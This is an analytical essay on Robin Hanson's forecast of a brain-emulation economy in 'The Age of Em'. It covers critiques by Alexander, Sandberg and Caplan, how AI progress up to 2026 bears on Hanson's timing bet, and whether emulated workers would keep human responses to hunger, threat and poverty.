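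The exception depends on how engineers would make an upload. Programmers can move a program to a new computer language without knowing how the whole program works, as long as they understand its original language. Similarly, engineers could copy a brain if they knew how its smallest units respond to signals, even if they didn't know how those units add up to a mind. People would then know roughly how the new workers behave, even though nobody could explain how they think, because people have always lived among minds like these.

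Hanson stopped the forecast where this advantage ends. He wrote that engineers may eventually build human-level AI at a competitive cost, or learn enough about brains to merge two copies or split off part of a mind. That would end the upload era, and he found it "particularly hard to project beyond this point".

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson applies standard academic science to ems. According to the overview in the first chapter, he begins with physics and electrical engineering, moves on to economics and business, and finishes with sociology and psychology. The later conclusions depend more on ems having human minds. Pipes of iced water will cool a hot computer whatever program runs on it. Wages will fall if employers can copy workers who are good enough at their jobs. But conclusions about tiredness, friendship and religion require the worker to have a human brain, or something very like one.

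Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) picks out a typical example. People doing mental work lose about 0.1% of their performance per minute and regain about 1% per minute of rest, so they need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, with no more than an hour or two between breaks. Hanson concludes that employers would design many em tasks to last about an hour. Researchers measured those rates in living people, but the conclusion also applies to ems if the tiredness comes from the brain, because an em has the same brain. We couldn't infer this about a mind of another design, which might not tire at all.

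Anders Sandberg, who has studied how engineers might emulate brains, agrees in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that it is hard to say anything about a world with AI engineered from scratch, and that neuroscience and economics make the em world somewhat more predictable. But he thinks one of Hanson's largest conclusions, that the economy should grow very fast, holds for AI as well as ems, because a company whose workers are software can turn money for hardware almost directly into labour.

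He also expected specialists to dispute some of what Hanson presents as settled, and he wondered about the generalisations on farmers and foragers. The method can carry a finding over to emulations only if the finding is correct and what it describes comes from the brain. The tiredness of an office worker seems to meet both conditions. The link between poverty and piety meets them less clearly, since the best evidence for it compares nations rather than individuals.

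In 1994 Hanson did not use the link between wealth and values. He thought that few people capable of being productive uploads would accept a subsistence wage, but that those few would leave the most copies, so their values would soon become typical. He treated adults' ability to adjust to hardship mainly as a limit on how fast values could change after that. He added the surveys of rich and poor nations, and the comparison with farmers, only later.

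### Other forecasts built on copied people

Like Hanson, Carl Shulman based his analysis on copied emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He assumed that emulations could replace human labour in almost every job and would cost little to copy. He argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker ants do for their colony.

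*Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* (2021), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, asks readers to imagine people much like us who live on computers, where they can copy themselves and run at different speeds. Karnofsky expected this to raise productivity enormously. He also thought it would transform social science, because people could give several copies of themselves different lives and compare the results. Such comparisons could test how wealth affects values, an experiment nobody can run on a nation.

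Shulman's forecast depends less on human minds than Karnofsky's does. Shulman's argument relies mostly on copying and selection, so something like it might apply to any software worker that cares about its own continuation. Karnofsky's experiments would teach us about people only if the copies are people. Later in the same series, he discussed AI systems that automate scientific and technological progress, and his argument about them doesn't require them to resemble humans.

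### What the premises buy

Hanson's forecast depends on more than the assumption that emulations have human minds. He assumes that engineers copy brains as black boxes, that they can make only limited changes to the copies, that copies are cheap, that markets are competitive, and that no worldwide authority restricts copying. He thinks some of these assumptions are likely and chose others partly because they keep the analysis simple.

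Copying a brain as a black box means reproducing what its parts do without understanding the whole. Hanson can therefore forecast human-level workers without assuming a breakthrough in the theory of intelligence. But the copy includes all of a worker's human features, so an employer who wants an engineer's skill also gets her need for sleep and her feelings about her boss. If it were possible to extract the skill alone, much of Hanson's sociology would no longer apply.

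Ems stay human after they arrive because there is a limit on how much they can be changed. Hanson allows for some useful adjustments, which he calls tweaks, but he expects almost all ems to stay near the range of human variation. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor reports that Hanson accepts enhancements that might at most double an em's IQ before the gains run out. The reviewer found his reasons somewhat plausible but doubted that they would convince many sceptics. The forecast of ems' values depends heavily on this limit, because if a company could switch off an em's taste for leisure, it would hardly matter how poverty affects that taste.

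Cheap copying makes the ems poor. Hanson illustrated this in 1994 with an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could even start out in debt for its own hardware, if its wages would cover the payments. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they will keep making copies until the pay for contract law falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks exist.

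Because Hanson expects strong competition, he can infer which traits will be common from which traits are productive. If married, religious or conscientious people do better work, and the economy quickly weeds out less productive workers, then most ems should be married, religious and conscientious. Hanson can therefore predict religious ems without assuming that poverty makes anyone religious. Alexander called it dangerous for a forecaster to assume that people will converge on whatever is most efficient. He compared this to the reasoning of John Watkins, an engineer who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

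The forecast's premises about copying and competition depend on weak global regulation. Hanson grants that strong worldwide control of copying could prevent low wages, but he thinks it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. In 1994 he argued that banning uploads without worldwide agreement would only delay them until another country developed them. If governments capped the number of copies, wages could stay high, and ems would avoid the poverty that Hanson thinks might make them more like farmers.

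### The bet on timing

*If Uploads Come First* starts from the possibility that AI is hard to build. The human brain is one of the most complex systems known, and Hanson suspected that designing something equally intelligent would be among the hardest tasks engineers ever faced. This was his impression after nine years of AI research, and he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. In *The Age of Em*, he predicted more specifically that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived.

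He later gave a theoretical reason in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, an Overcoming Bias post that compares the "code" in our heads with the code that people write. Programmers keep a large program manageable in two main ways. They can make it modular, so that a change in one part forces few changes elsewhere, or they can make it more abstract, replacing several similar pieces with one general piece. A good abstract design takes a lot of searching, whereas a programmer who needs a new function can usually open a blank file and write one. Written code therefore tends to be modular but not very well organised. It also rots, meaning that each adaptation to new conditions makes it more fragile and harder to change, until someone rewrites it from scratch.

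Evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware, so it could not write new software from scratch. Because brains take up room and use a lot of energy, adding an ability meant growing more brain, giving up an old ability, or organising what was already there more efficiently. Hanson argues that, over a very long time, this produced a tangled package that nobody can easily split into useful parts, but that is unusually well integrated and general. In a later Overcoming Bias post, he concluded that matching it on the tasks where brains excel would take unrealistically large investments for a long time, whereas copying it would be much easier.

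Critics disputed both halves of the comparison. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire argued in 2015 that the open-source software running the internet was a counterexample to Hanson's claim about rot, and Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?* was a reply to him. In June 2016, in a thread on the Extropy mailing list headed *Critical take on The Age of Em*, another critic argued that brains organise themselves. In this account, a few generic principles act on local input to produce the brain's detailed structure, and the critic reckoned that these principles are far smaller than the structures they produce. If so, engineers would need a good learning procedure and plenty of data, and would not have to write anything as complicated as an adult brain.

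Hanson also had to show that the em era would last long enough to be worth forecasting. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he estimated that, at past rates, other AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries is twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months. But Hanson expects typical ems to run so fast that they could complete a career of a century or more within one doubling. They would therefore experience the era as at least a thousand years, which leaves plenty of time for values to change.

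Some critics replied that ems would finish AI research almost at once. A million excellent researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, might work a hundred billion times faster than today's field and do three centuries of its work in a tenth of a second. Hanson answered that an em at that speed would cost at least a million times as much as one at human speed, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford a million of them. He added that research progress seems to rise only with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. Even the square root of the critics' figure would shorten three centuries to about eight hours, so his reply depends mostly on the cost.

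### How confident was Hanson?

Hanson thought there was less than one chance in a thousand that events would match his scenario exactly, but he expected it to be useful for a wide range of similar futures. Alexander, on 28 May 2016, and Sandberg both quoted him as expecting to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% unconditionally. When Hanson later quoted the passage on Overcoming Bias, the unconditional figure was 5%. He may have lowered it for the revised paperback, which came out in June 2018, two years after the June 2016 hardback.

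The numbers also give a rough idea of how likely he thought his assumptions were. If the analysis is useful only when they hold, their chance is about one in three (10% divided by 30%) or one in six (5% divided by 30%). These estimates are loose because he stated each figure as a minimum. In an interview for Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he said that he didn't know whether ems would come first, and that the future matters enough to deserve a hundred books on a hundred scenarios that each have a 1% chance.

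In the post that quoted 5%, he raised his unconditional estimate to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. He wrote the post after the book and apparently before late 2021, since he used Windows 10 as an example of a current version of Windows. He had come to think that ems could stay competitive in many jobs for a long time even if other software did most of the work, and that his scenario would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income.

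The bet he proposed is narrower than the word "unconditional" suggests, because it only concerns a period that begins when ems become as cheap as the median human worker. If ems never arrive, nobody can win or lose it. The book could have an 80% chance of being a good guide to an em economy even if the chance of such an economy ever existing is much smaller.

### The bet in late 2026

Engineers have not emulated a human brain, and no AI system can do every human job, so the timing bet is technically still open. But the evidence since 2016 weighs heavily against Hanson. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR lowered its recent figures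 by up to a fifth in March, but in May it put a newer model at 16 hours or more, which is about as far as its tasks can reliably measure. These are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success, so the figures don't show that a model could take over a whole job. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the field of AI needs centuries.

Cautious forecasters also expect AI much sooner than Hanson did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a demanding definition, requiring AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it around 2050. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries puts even the typical subfield after 2200, and he guessed that ems would take roughly a century.

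Hanson's theory of code probably misled him because it compared brains mainly with programs that people write. He mentioned only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produces "a few parts of artificial code", but developers now build the most capable AI systems that way. Like the brain he described, a trained network is densely connected, hard to divide into useful pieces, and general in what it can do. Developers produced this integration by running a learning procedure on a lot of data, roughly as the critic on the Extropy list had suggested.

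Hanson has a partial defence, since he prefers to measure progress by income, and people still earn most of the world's income. He also predicted that cheap ems would take back many jobs that people had lost to computers. That could still happen if ems arrive after trained models, but they would enter an economy already full of artificial workers. Their pay would depend on how cheaply a trained model could do the same job.

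The argument from method still holds because it makes no claim about dates. If the workers are copies of human minds, what we know about humans applies to them, whether they arrive in 2050 or 2300. Hanson similarly wrote in a May 2017 note that his forecasts don't depend much on when the transition happens. If trained models do the work instead, the method gives us a reason for caution, because any inference that relied on the worker having a human brain needs new evidence. Inferences that relied only on cheap copying may still apply. As early as 1994, Hanson advised readers to prepare for falling wages in the same way whether AI or uploads came first.

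Hanson's contrast between a copied mind and a mind designed from scratch also leaves out language models, which are neither. Social science might apply to them better than his argument would suggest, though only to the extent that they learned human behaviour in training.

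## Which of these responses would an emulated person keep?

Hanson can apply findings about people to ems because an em has a human brain. But a brain responds to poverty only when signs of poverty reach it, and in a living person many of those signs come from the rest of the body. An em with a perfect copy of its original's brain could still respond differently to low pay if the emulation left out bodily signals such as hunger.

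### What a copy has to include

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, using definitions that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by whatever means. An emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

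A comfortable person's diary contains little about how that person would behave if poor, so a model trained on the diary would have little basis for predicting it. An emulation of the person's brain would include whatever produces that behaviour, even if the person had never been poor.

This requires much more than a list of which neurons connect to which. Engineers would also need the strength of each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, because much of what a person has learned depends on those strengths. They would need each cell's type, since different types release different chemicals and respond differently to the same input, and the rules by which synapses change, without which the em could not learn. They would also need the signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons release neuromodulators, such as dopamine and norepinephrine, that can spread through the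 surrounding tissue and change how many other cells respond. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, often work this way too. Hormones from other organs also reach the brain in the blood.

Nobody knows which of these details a faithful emulation could leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question and list hormones among the things that might be necessary.

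### How hunger, threat and rank reach the brain

Hunger depends heavily on hormones. Fat cells release leptin, roughly in proportion to the amount of fat stored, and an empty stomach releases ghrelin. Both act on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. When leptin falls and ghrelin rises, neurons there that promote eating become more active, and food becomes harder to ignore.

An em has no fat cells or stomach, so engineers would have to decide which hormone signals its hypothalamus receives. If they left out leptin, the em might feel starved all the time, because a lack of leptin normally means that the body's fat has run down. People born without working leptin are ravenous however much they eat. The obvious solution is to supply the hormone levels of a well-fed person, and Hanson presumably has something like this in mind when he writes that ems never need to eat and feel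 no intense hunger. The em's hunger would then depend on the levels engineers chose, however rich or poor the em was.

The response to threats begins inside the brain. When a person sees danger, or merely thinks of it, a cluster of cells in the brainstem called the locus coeruleus releases norepinephrine, which affects attention and heart rate. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain’s Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes a study of mice at the Allen Institute that found separate routes within this cluster, which scientists used to think broadcast one uniform signal. Cells near the top connect mainly to the cortex and forebrain, and became active when mice changed their choices after a bad outcome. Cells near the bottom connect to the brainstem and spinal cord, and fired faster just before mice ignored cues that might have led to a reward. If humans are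 similar, engineers could not reproduce the response with a single stress setting.

A slower response to threat involves the rest of the body. The hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands above the kidneys, which release cortisol. Cortisol raises blood sugar and enters the brain, where it affects memory and turns down the signal that caused its release. In an em without adrenal glands, the signal would go out, but no cortisol would come back to turn it down. Engineers would have to model the glands or choose a cortisol level themselves.

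People work out their rank from how others treat them, such as who interrupts them and who laughs at their jokes, because no organ measures it. Their testosterone and cortisol levels may then change, though the pattern is less regular in humans than in many other animals. Since people see and hear the signs of rank, a good virtual office could supply all of them. An em would probably keep its response to rank more easily than its responses to hunger or threat.

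The body has no organ that senses income, so people learn about it from sources such as payslips and demands for rent. Poverty can cause hunger, cold and illness, which the brain detects through signals from the body. It can also cause worry, because the person understands what an empty account will lead to. A good brain scan should preserve that understanding and much of the capacity for worry, but the bodily effects depend on what kind of body engineers build.

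### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring several times, so it is the best animal for testing how much wiring explains. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the activity of the others with a microscope. They did this in 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

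The researchers compared the results with a model that predicted each response from the wiring diagram. Neuron pairs with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more, but the overall fit was so poor that it scored below zero on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Many directly connected neurons did not respond reliably to each other, and some with no direct connection responded strongly. The researchers then adjusted the strength of every connection to fit their measurements as well as possible, without adding new connections. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

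Part of the explanation was signalling outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals this way. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still poorly. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron it has no direct connection to, but in the mutants these responses were weak or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, and some of the signals took effect in under a second.

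These results may not apply fully to people. Chemicals that spread by diffusion can cross a worm's head quickly, but Randi and colleagues point out that a larger brain might limit their speed, strength or reach. The worms were also immobilised and came from an engineered strain that is less active than normal worms.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped the possible chemical connections instead of measuring responses. They counted two neurons as connected if one makes a neuropeptide, the other has a receptor for it, and the two are close enough for the signal to arrive. Even under their stricter distance rule, more than a third of all possible connections exist, compared with about 2.5% for synapses. The two networks overlap very little. In the wiring diagram, the neurons of the worm's throat, which it uses for feeding,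 form a nearly separate circuit, but every type of neuron there receives at least 90% of its incoming neuropeptide connections from elsewhere in the body.

The map shows possible signals, and the worm may not use all of them. Still, the same kinds of molecule appear throughout the animal kingdom. Neuropeptides help to control feeding, sleep, arousal, reproduction and learning in many species, and most neurons in the mouse cortex make several of them. Doctors treat insomnia with drugs that block the receptors for orexin, a human neuropeptide. *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris* (De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuropeptide network even in a freshwater animal that has no brain.

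A wiring diagram misses the signals most involved in responses to scarcity, so an em built from wiring alone might remember being hungry but never become hungry again.

### How far engineers have got

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. The table summarises the position in late 2025, mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at the same time | Models |
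|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half of the nervous system | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | Complete for adults of both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About one million, or 1% of the brain | Large models of the cortex that infer most of the wiring |
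| Human | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples in hospital patients | Tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

The mouse sample published in 2025 is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. A cubic millimetre of tissue is too small to show where some neurons send their signals. In the Allen Institute study, one neuron in the locus coeruleus had an axon, the fibre that carries its signals, more than 70 centimetres long. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

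The fly is the largest animal for which anyone has a complete neural map. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* maps the brain and nerve cord of a single male, which together contain more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Researchers who compared male and female flies found 289 neurons that only males have and 71 that only females have, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. They need many more maps to learn how much individuals of the same sex vary. This variation matters for ems because a map of a typical brain would not be enough to make one.

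In September 2026 people online connected the male fly's map to video games and a robot, and some claimed that the fly was playing. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault disagreed in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), writing that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play a music game had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. The startup Eon Systems has made a more serious claim, that it connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from research published in 2024, and that the company had not released the new part, the link to the body.

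Most current brain models leave out neuromodulation. Such a model might reproduce how a fly feeds, but it would have no obvious way to change its behavior after a day without food, and that change is one of the simplest responses to scarcity.

A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cortex. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny as saying of such work that "we can't make simulations of the brain", only simulations of its size. A network with as many neurons as a particular person's brain has none of that person's memories if its connections are wrong.

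Measurement is therefore the larger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of tracing and checking one neuron at roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 each, tracing and checking the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price may keep falling. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. It also argues that a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades, which is sooner than Hanson guessed.

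Even a perfect map would not show the brain's activity, because scanning at this resolution requires dead tissue. Recordings from living brains with enough detail usually last minutes or hours, which is far too short to observe how anyone changes over a year of poverty. A project at Stanford avoids the need for a complete map. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes its plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a twin would probably be closer to the diary model than to an em, and if the data came from financially comfortable volunteers, its behaviour under hardship would be a guess.

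Employers might not notice missing responses, because they would test an em by checking whether it remembers its past and does its job well. An em that passed could still lack the slow chemical processes behind hunger or long-term stress, and nobody would find out until it faced circumstances very different from those in the tests.

### An accountant from Denmark

Suppose engineers overcome these problems and scan a forty-year-old Danish accountant, whose copies then work for subsistence pay. The three channels through which values can change with an economy would carry over to the copies to different degrees.

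An emulated person would keep the rules by which she adjusted to her circumstances as an adult. Some of these rules depend only on her existing preferences and her knowledge that she is poor. Like the American households who took a survey before payday, she would be more impatient to receive money when she had little. If the effect seen in British lottery winners also works in reverse, becoming poor would make her slightly more favourable to redistribution. Other adjustments, such as the effects of long stress on mood and memory, would carry over only if engineers had modelled the chemistry involved.

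Adjustment also takes time, and most of Hanson's ems may not have it. He expects most ems at any moment to be short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, that split off to do a task lasting several hours and then end or retire. A change that takes months would have to happen to the longer-lived em from which the spurs split. Hanson also expects people to restore depressed ems from versions saved before the depression began. If employers did the same with ems that poverty had made anxious or resentful, they would erase the adjustment each time it appeared.

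The accountant also keeps the effects of growing up secure, in a country with good schools and a generous welfare state, and every copy remembers that childhood. In Inglehart's surveys, hard times changed each generation's answers only until the economy recovered, so the first ems might keep the values of secure people for a long time. But the accountant's pay, unlike the European economy, would never recover. She might also stay poor for longer than any human has lived, because Hanson expects ems' productivity to peak at a subjective age anywhere from 50 to a few centuries, and no survey has followed people through anything similar.

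Later ems might have a different kind of youth. Hanson expects them to remember working hard when young, in experiences designed to make them more productive. Whoever designed those experiences would decide how secure the young em felt. If Inglehart is right about formative years, farmer-like values would be most likely to develop during this kind of youth, at least a generation after the first scans.

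The scan includes none of Denmark's institutions. The accountant would remember how a trade union works, and she and her copies could found one, but they would need members and legal rights. The same is true of churches. If the link between wealth and values works mainly through a country's institutions, she would have lost much of what supported her old attitudes.

### Poor but comfortable

In 2010, Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that low incomes might help fear-based norms take hold among ems. That is hard to reconcile with *The Age of Em*, where workers have very little to fear. Both accounts can be true only if something other than hunger or shame makes ems afraid.

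This section considers which signals could still trigger a poor em's response. The analysis is this report's own, based on Hanson's premises and the human evidence, and neither he nor his critics have taken this position.

Hunger can't shape an em's values if engineers keep its hormones at comfortable levels. Rank might, but not because of pay. Hanson expects wages to vary little among ems but faster ems to have higher status, so an em that moved to a slower class would feel the loss even if its wage still covered its costs. Wanting rank could make an em work harder or defer to its superiors, but this would happen in a rich em society too.

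Hanson explained farmers' norms by their fear of death. This explanation applies less well to ems, because he expects them to fear the end of one copy much less than people fear death. An em may think of it as forgetting an afternoon. Hanson does expect ems to fear mind theft, in which someone steals a copy and can then abuse it, but this danger threatens rich ems too.

Employers could deliberately create fear. Caplan asked on Econlib why the ems' creators wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain or sudden death. Hanson's book had argued that pain must be a poor motivator in skilled work, since employers today hardly ever use it. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that pain and fear have worked on skilled people who couldn't leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed, and they built the bomb. Caplan's argument depends on whether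 ems can refuse a job, which is a matter of law and of who controls the hardware. If they can't, they may well be obedient and afraid, but captivity would be the cause of both this and their low pay.

The remaining candidate is dependence. Like a poor farming family that needs its neighbours' help, an em on a subsistence wage would depend on whoever could support it when it had no work. In Hanson's forecast that would often be its copy clan, which helps its members, is legally liable for what they do and regulates their behaviour to protect its reputation. A clan that could refuse help would have real power to enforce its norms, even if its members never felt hungry.

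Part of Hanson's 2010 suggestion would then still hold. The norms would be whatever the clan found useful, such as discretion and reliable work, and dependence does not require religion or strict views on sex. Hanson allowed for this in 2010, when he wrote of keeping the farmers' stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control while dropping specifics such as sexual monogamy. On this account, an em's conformity would also follow its dependence more closely than its wage. A poor em with a guaranteed retirement might speak its mind, while a better-paid em whose clan could cut off its support at any time might not.

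### A wage paid in computing time

Hanson wrote in a comment on Econlib that ems need computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication to subsist. Suppose one of the accountant's copies receives her wage in computing time, and one computing hour covers everything she needs to experience one hour. This example, too, is original analysis. She earns 2.4 computing hours for each hour of work, so if she works ten hours a day she earns 24, enough to run for the whole day, including sleep. She has saved 48 computing hours, enough for two days.

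Then her wage falls to 2 computing hours per hour of work. Ten hours of work now pay for only 20 hours of life, so her savings shrink by 4 hours a day and will run out in twelve days. To break even, she must work twelve hours a day.

If she does nothing, she feels no physical warning as her savings run down. A person who eats too little becomes hungry and weak long before starving, but her simulated body is as well fed on the twelfth day as on the first. When the account reaches zero, the computer pauses her, and she doesn't experience the pause. If someone restarts her a year later, she continues the thought she was having and learns from the date that time has passed.

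She wouldn't feel herself running more slowly either. Every neuron would slow down by the same amount, so no part of her brain could detect the change. If her virtual office slowed down with her, she would notice only that messages from outside arrived faster and that colleagues still running at the old speed were hard to talk to. Slowing down wouldn't help her budget, because each hour she experiences takes the same amount of computing at any speed.

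She would keep other responses. Twelve-hour days would tire her, since mental fatigue arises in the brain. She would worry as she saw the balance fall, and if the engineers had modelled the locus coeruleus well, she would feel a jolt of alarm when she opened the account. Whether weeks of worry wore her down would depend partly on how they had modelled cortisol. She would also notice if colleagues began to treat her as someone who would soon be gone.

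She would experience much of her poverty only as information. She would know that she earned just enough to exist, that her original had earned many times more in Copenhagen, and that she would be paused if her account ran out. Such facts affect people when they expect consequences. She learned in Denmark that unpaid bills bring trouble, so a low balance would probably frighten her at first. But if the balance stayed near zero for months and nothing bad happened, perhaps because her clan always lent her a few hours, the fear should fade, as learned fears usually do when the expected harm never comes. The fear should grow if colleagues disappeared when their accounts ran out.

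Her employer could also change what she feels without changing her pay. If engineers made her leptin fall and her ghrelin rise whenever her balance dropped, she would get hungrier as she got poorer, much as a farmer does after a bad harvest. They could just as easily leave her feeling well fed on the same wage.

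## Would competition among emulations remove the human responses?

An employer who can set an em's hunger can also choose whose brain to copy. Hanson expects firms to copy only the best workers in each field, according to Slate Star Codex, so almost all workers would be copies of a few exceptional people. Between May and October 2016, Alexander and Caplan argued that competition would then favour workers with hardly any human character left, and Hanson replied to both.

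### Drugs and edits

Alexander's review came first, on Slate Star Codex on 28 May. He wrote that many of the tweaks Hanson's scenario allows engineers to make to a copied brain would amount to simulated psychiatric drugs, and would work better than pills. An em has no body to suffer side effects, and engineers could apply a drug to one small region of the brain. They could also learn quickly by trying a treatment on thousands of copies and reloading any it harmed.

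Alexander first considered sexual desire, which would be easy to remove. *The Age of Em* grants that ems may suppress it, perhaps with a switch they control themselves. Alexander expected this almost at once, since a high dose of an ordinary antidepressant already does it. He next considered stimulants. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which hardly matter to a mind that engineers can restore from a backup, so he saw no reason why employers would not keep every worker on them. An em who drifted into philosophy while drafting a contract would get a larger dose. His last case was wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. If the boss held the switch, he thought, the worker's condition would be worse than slavery. He saw almost no interesting difference between an economy of such ems and one run by algorithms with no people in it.

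Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that Alexander underestimated how useful human behaviour is. Our desires and mental habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to discard them. Breaks raise output, and this effect doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. Mind-wandering distracts people from their current task but helps them find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them. Hanson cited Alexander himself, who wrote long essays while working full time in a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and doubted that drugs to suppress his other interests would make him much more productive.

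This reply applies to a drive only while the drive is useful. An em that never eats has little use for hunger, and only part of the response to poverty is useful to an employer. A worker who wants a bonus works harder for it, so her employer gains by leaving that desire alone. But the employer gains nothing from her dread at a falling balance if it ruins her concentration. Competition might therefore keep an em's desire for reward and remove much of her anxiety. That matters because, in Hanson's own account of farmers, fear gave norms their force. He also limited his claim to the early em era and offered no assurances about the long term.

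### Whom would the owners copy?

Caplan's objection, from early June, applies even if no one edits the emulations. He argued that Hanson applies findings about people in general to copies of a tiny, hand-picked group. On Econlib, he asked why firms wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If firms did, most of the detail in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of what happened, and ems would differ much less from other kinds of AI than Hanson supposed.

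Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that social scientists can already study workers unlike us. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today without being too different for us to understand. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people now alive.

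He also asked Caplan to grade the book against standard academic theories. Caplan (2016) placed it at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts. Caplan wrote that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard theory covers this question. If owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, he argued, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong.

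Caplan is right about what the forecast depends on, but his answer needs evidence too, and the evidence in the exchange leans against extreme docility. In *Human Seems Low Dimensional*, Hanson pointed to the best-paid actors, musicians, athletes and writers. A few of them can supply the whole world, and the people who choose them can search everywhere, yet they aren't extremely docile. This comparison slightly overstates his case, because stars, unlike accountants, are paid for their personalities. He also reported personality research that applies more generally. Psychologists group docility with submissiveness and dependence as "passivity", which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and low openness. Of these, only agreeableness tends to help in most jobs.

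### Would ems be slaves?

Caplan's owners could also frighten a worker who wasn't docile. He had already argued that pain motivates skilled people who can't quit. Later in June he added that historical slave owners could not tell a lazy worker from an incapable one. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill 90% of his slaves, so owners offered rewards as well. Caplan argued that em owners would not have this problem, because so many ems would descend from a few people whose abilities the owners knew.

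In mid-July Caplan set out his full case and narrowed his claim from all ems to a large majority of them. He argued that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Owners could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, then hold every later copy to the output they achieved. Kind treatment would cost more and more as the em economy grew, and ems chosen for docility, like farm animals, would not organise a rebellion. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe and nobody suffering.

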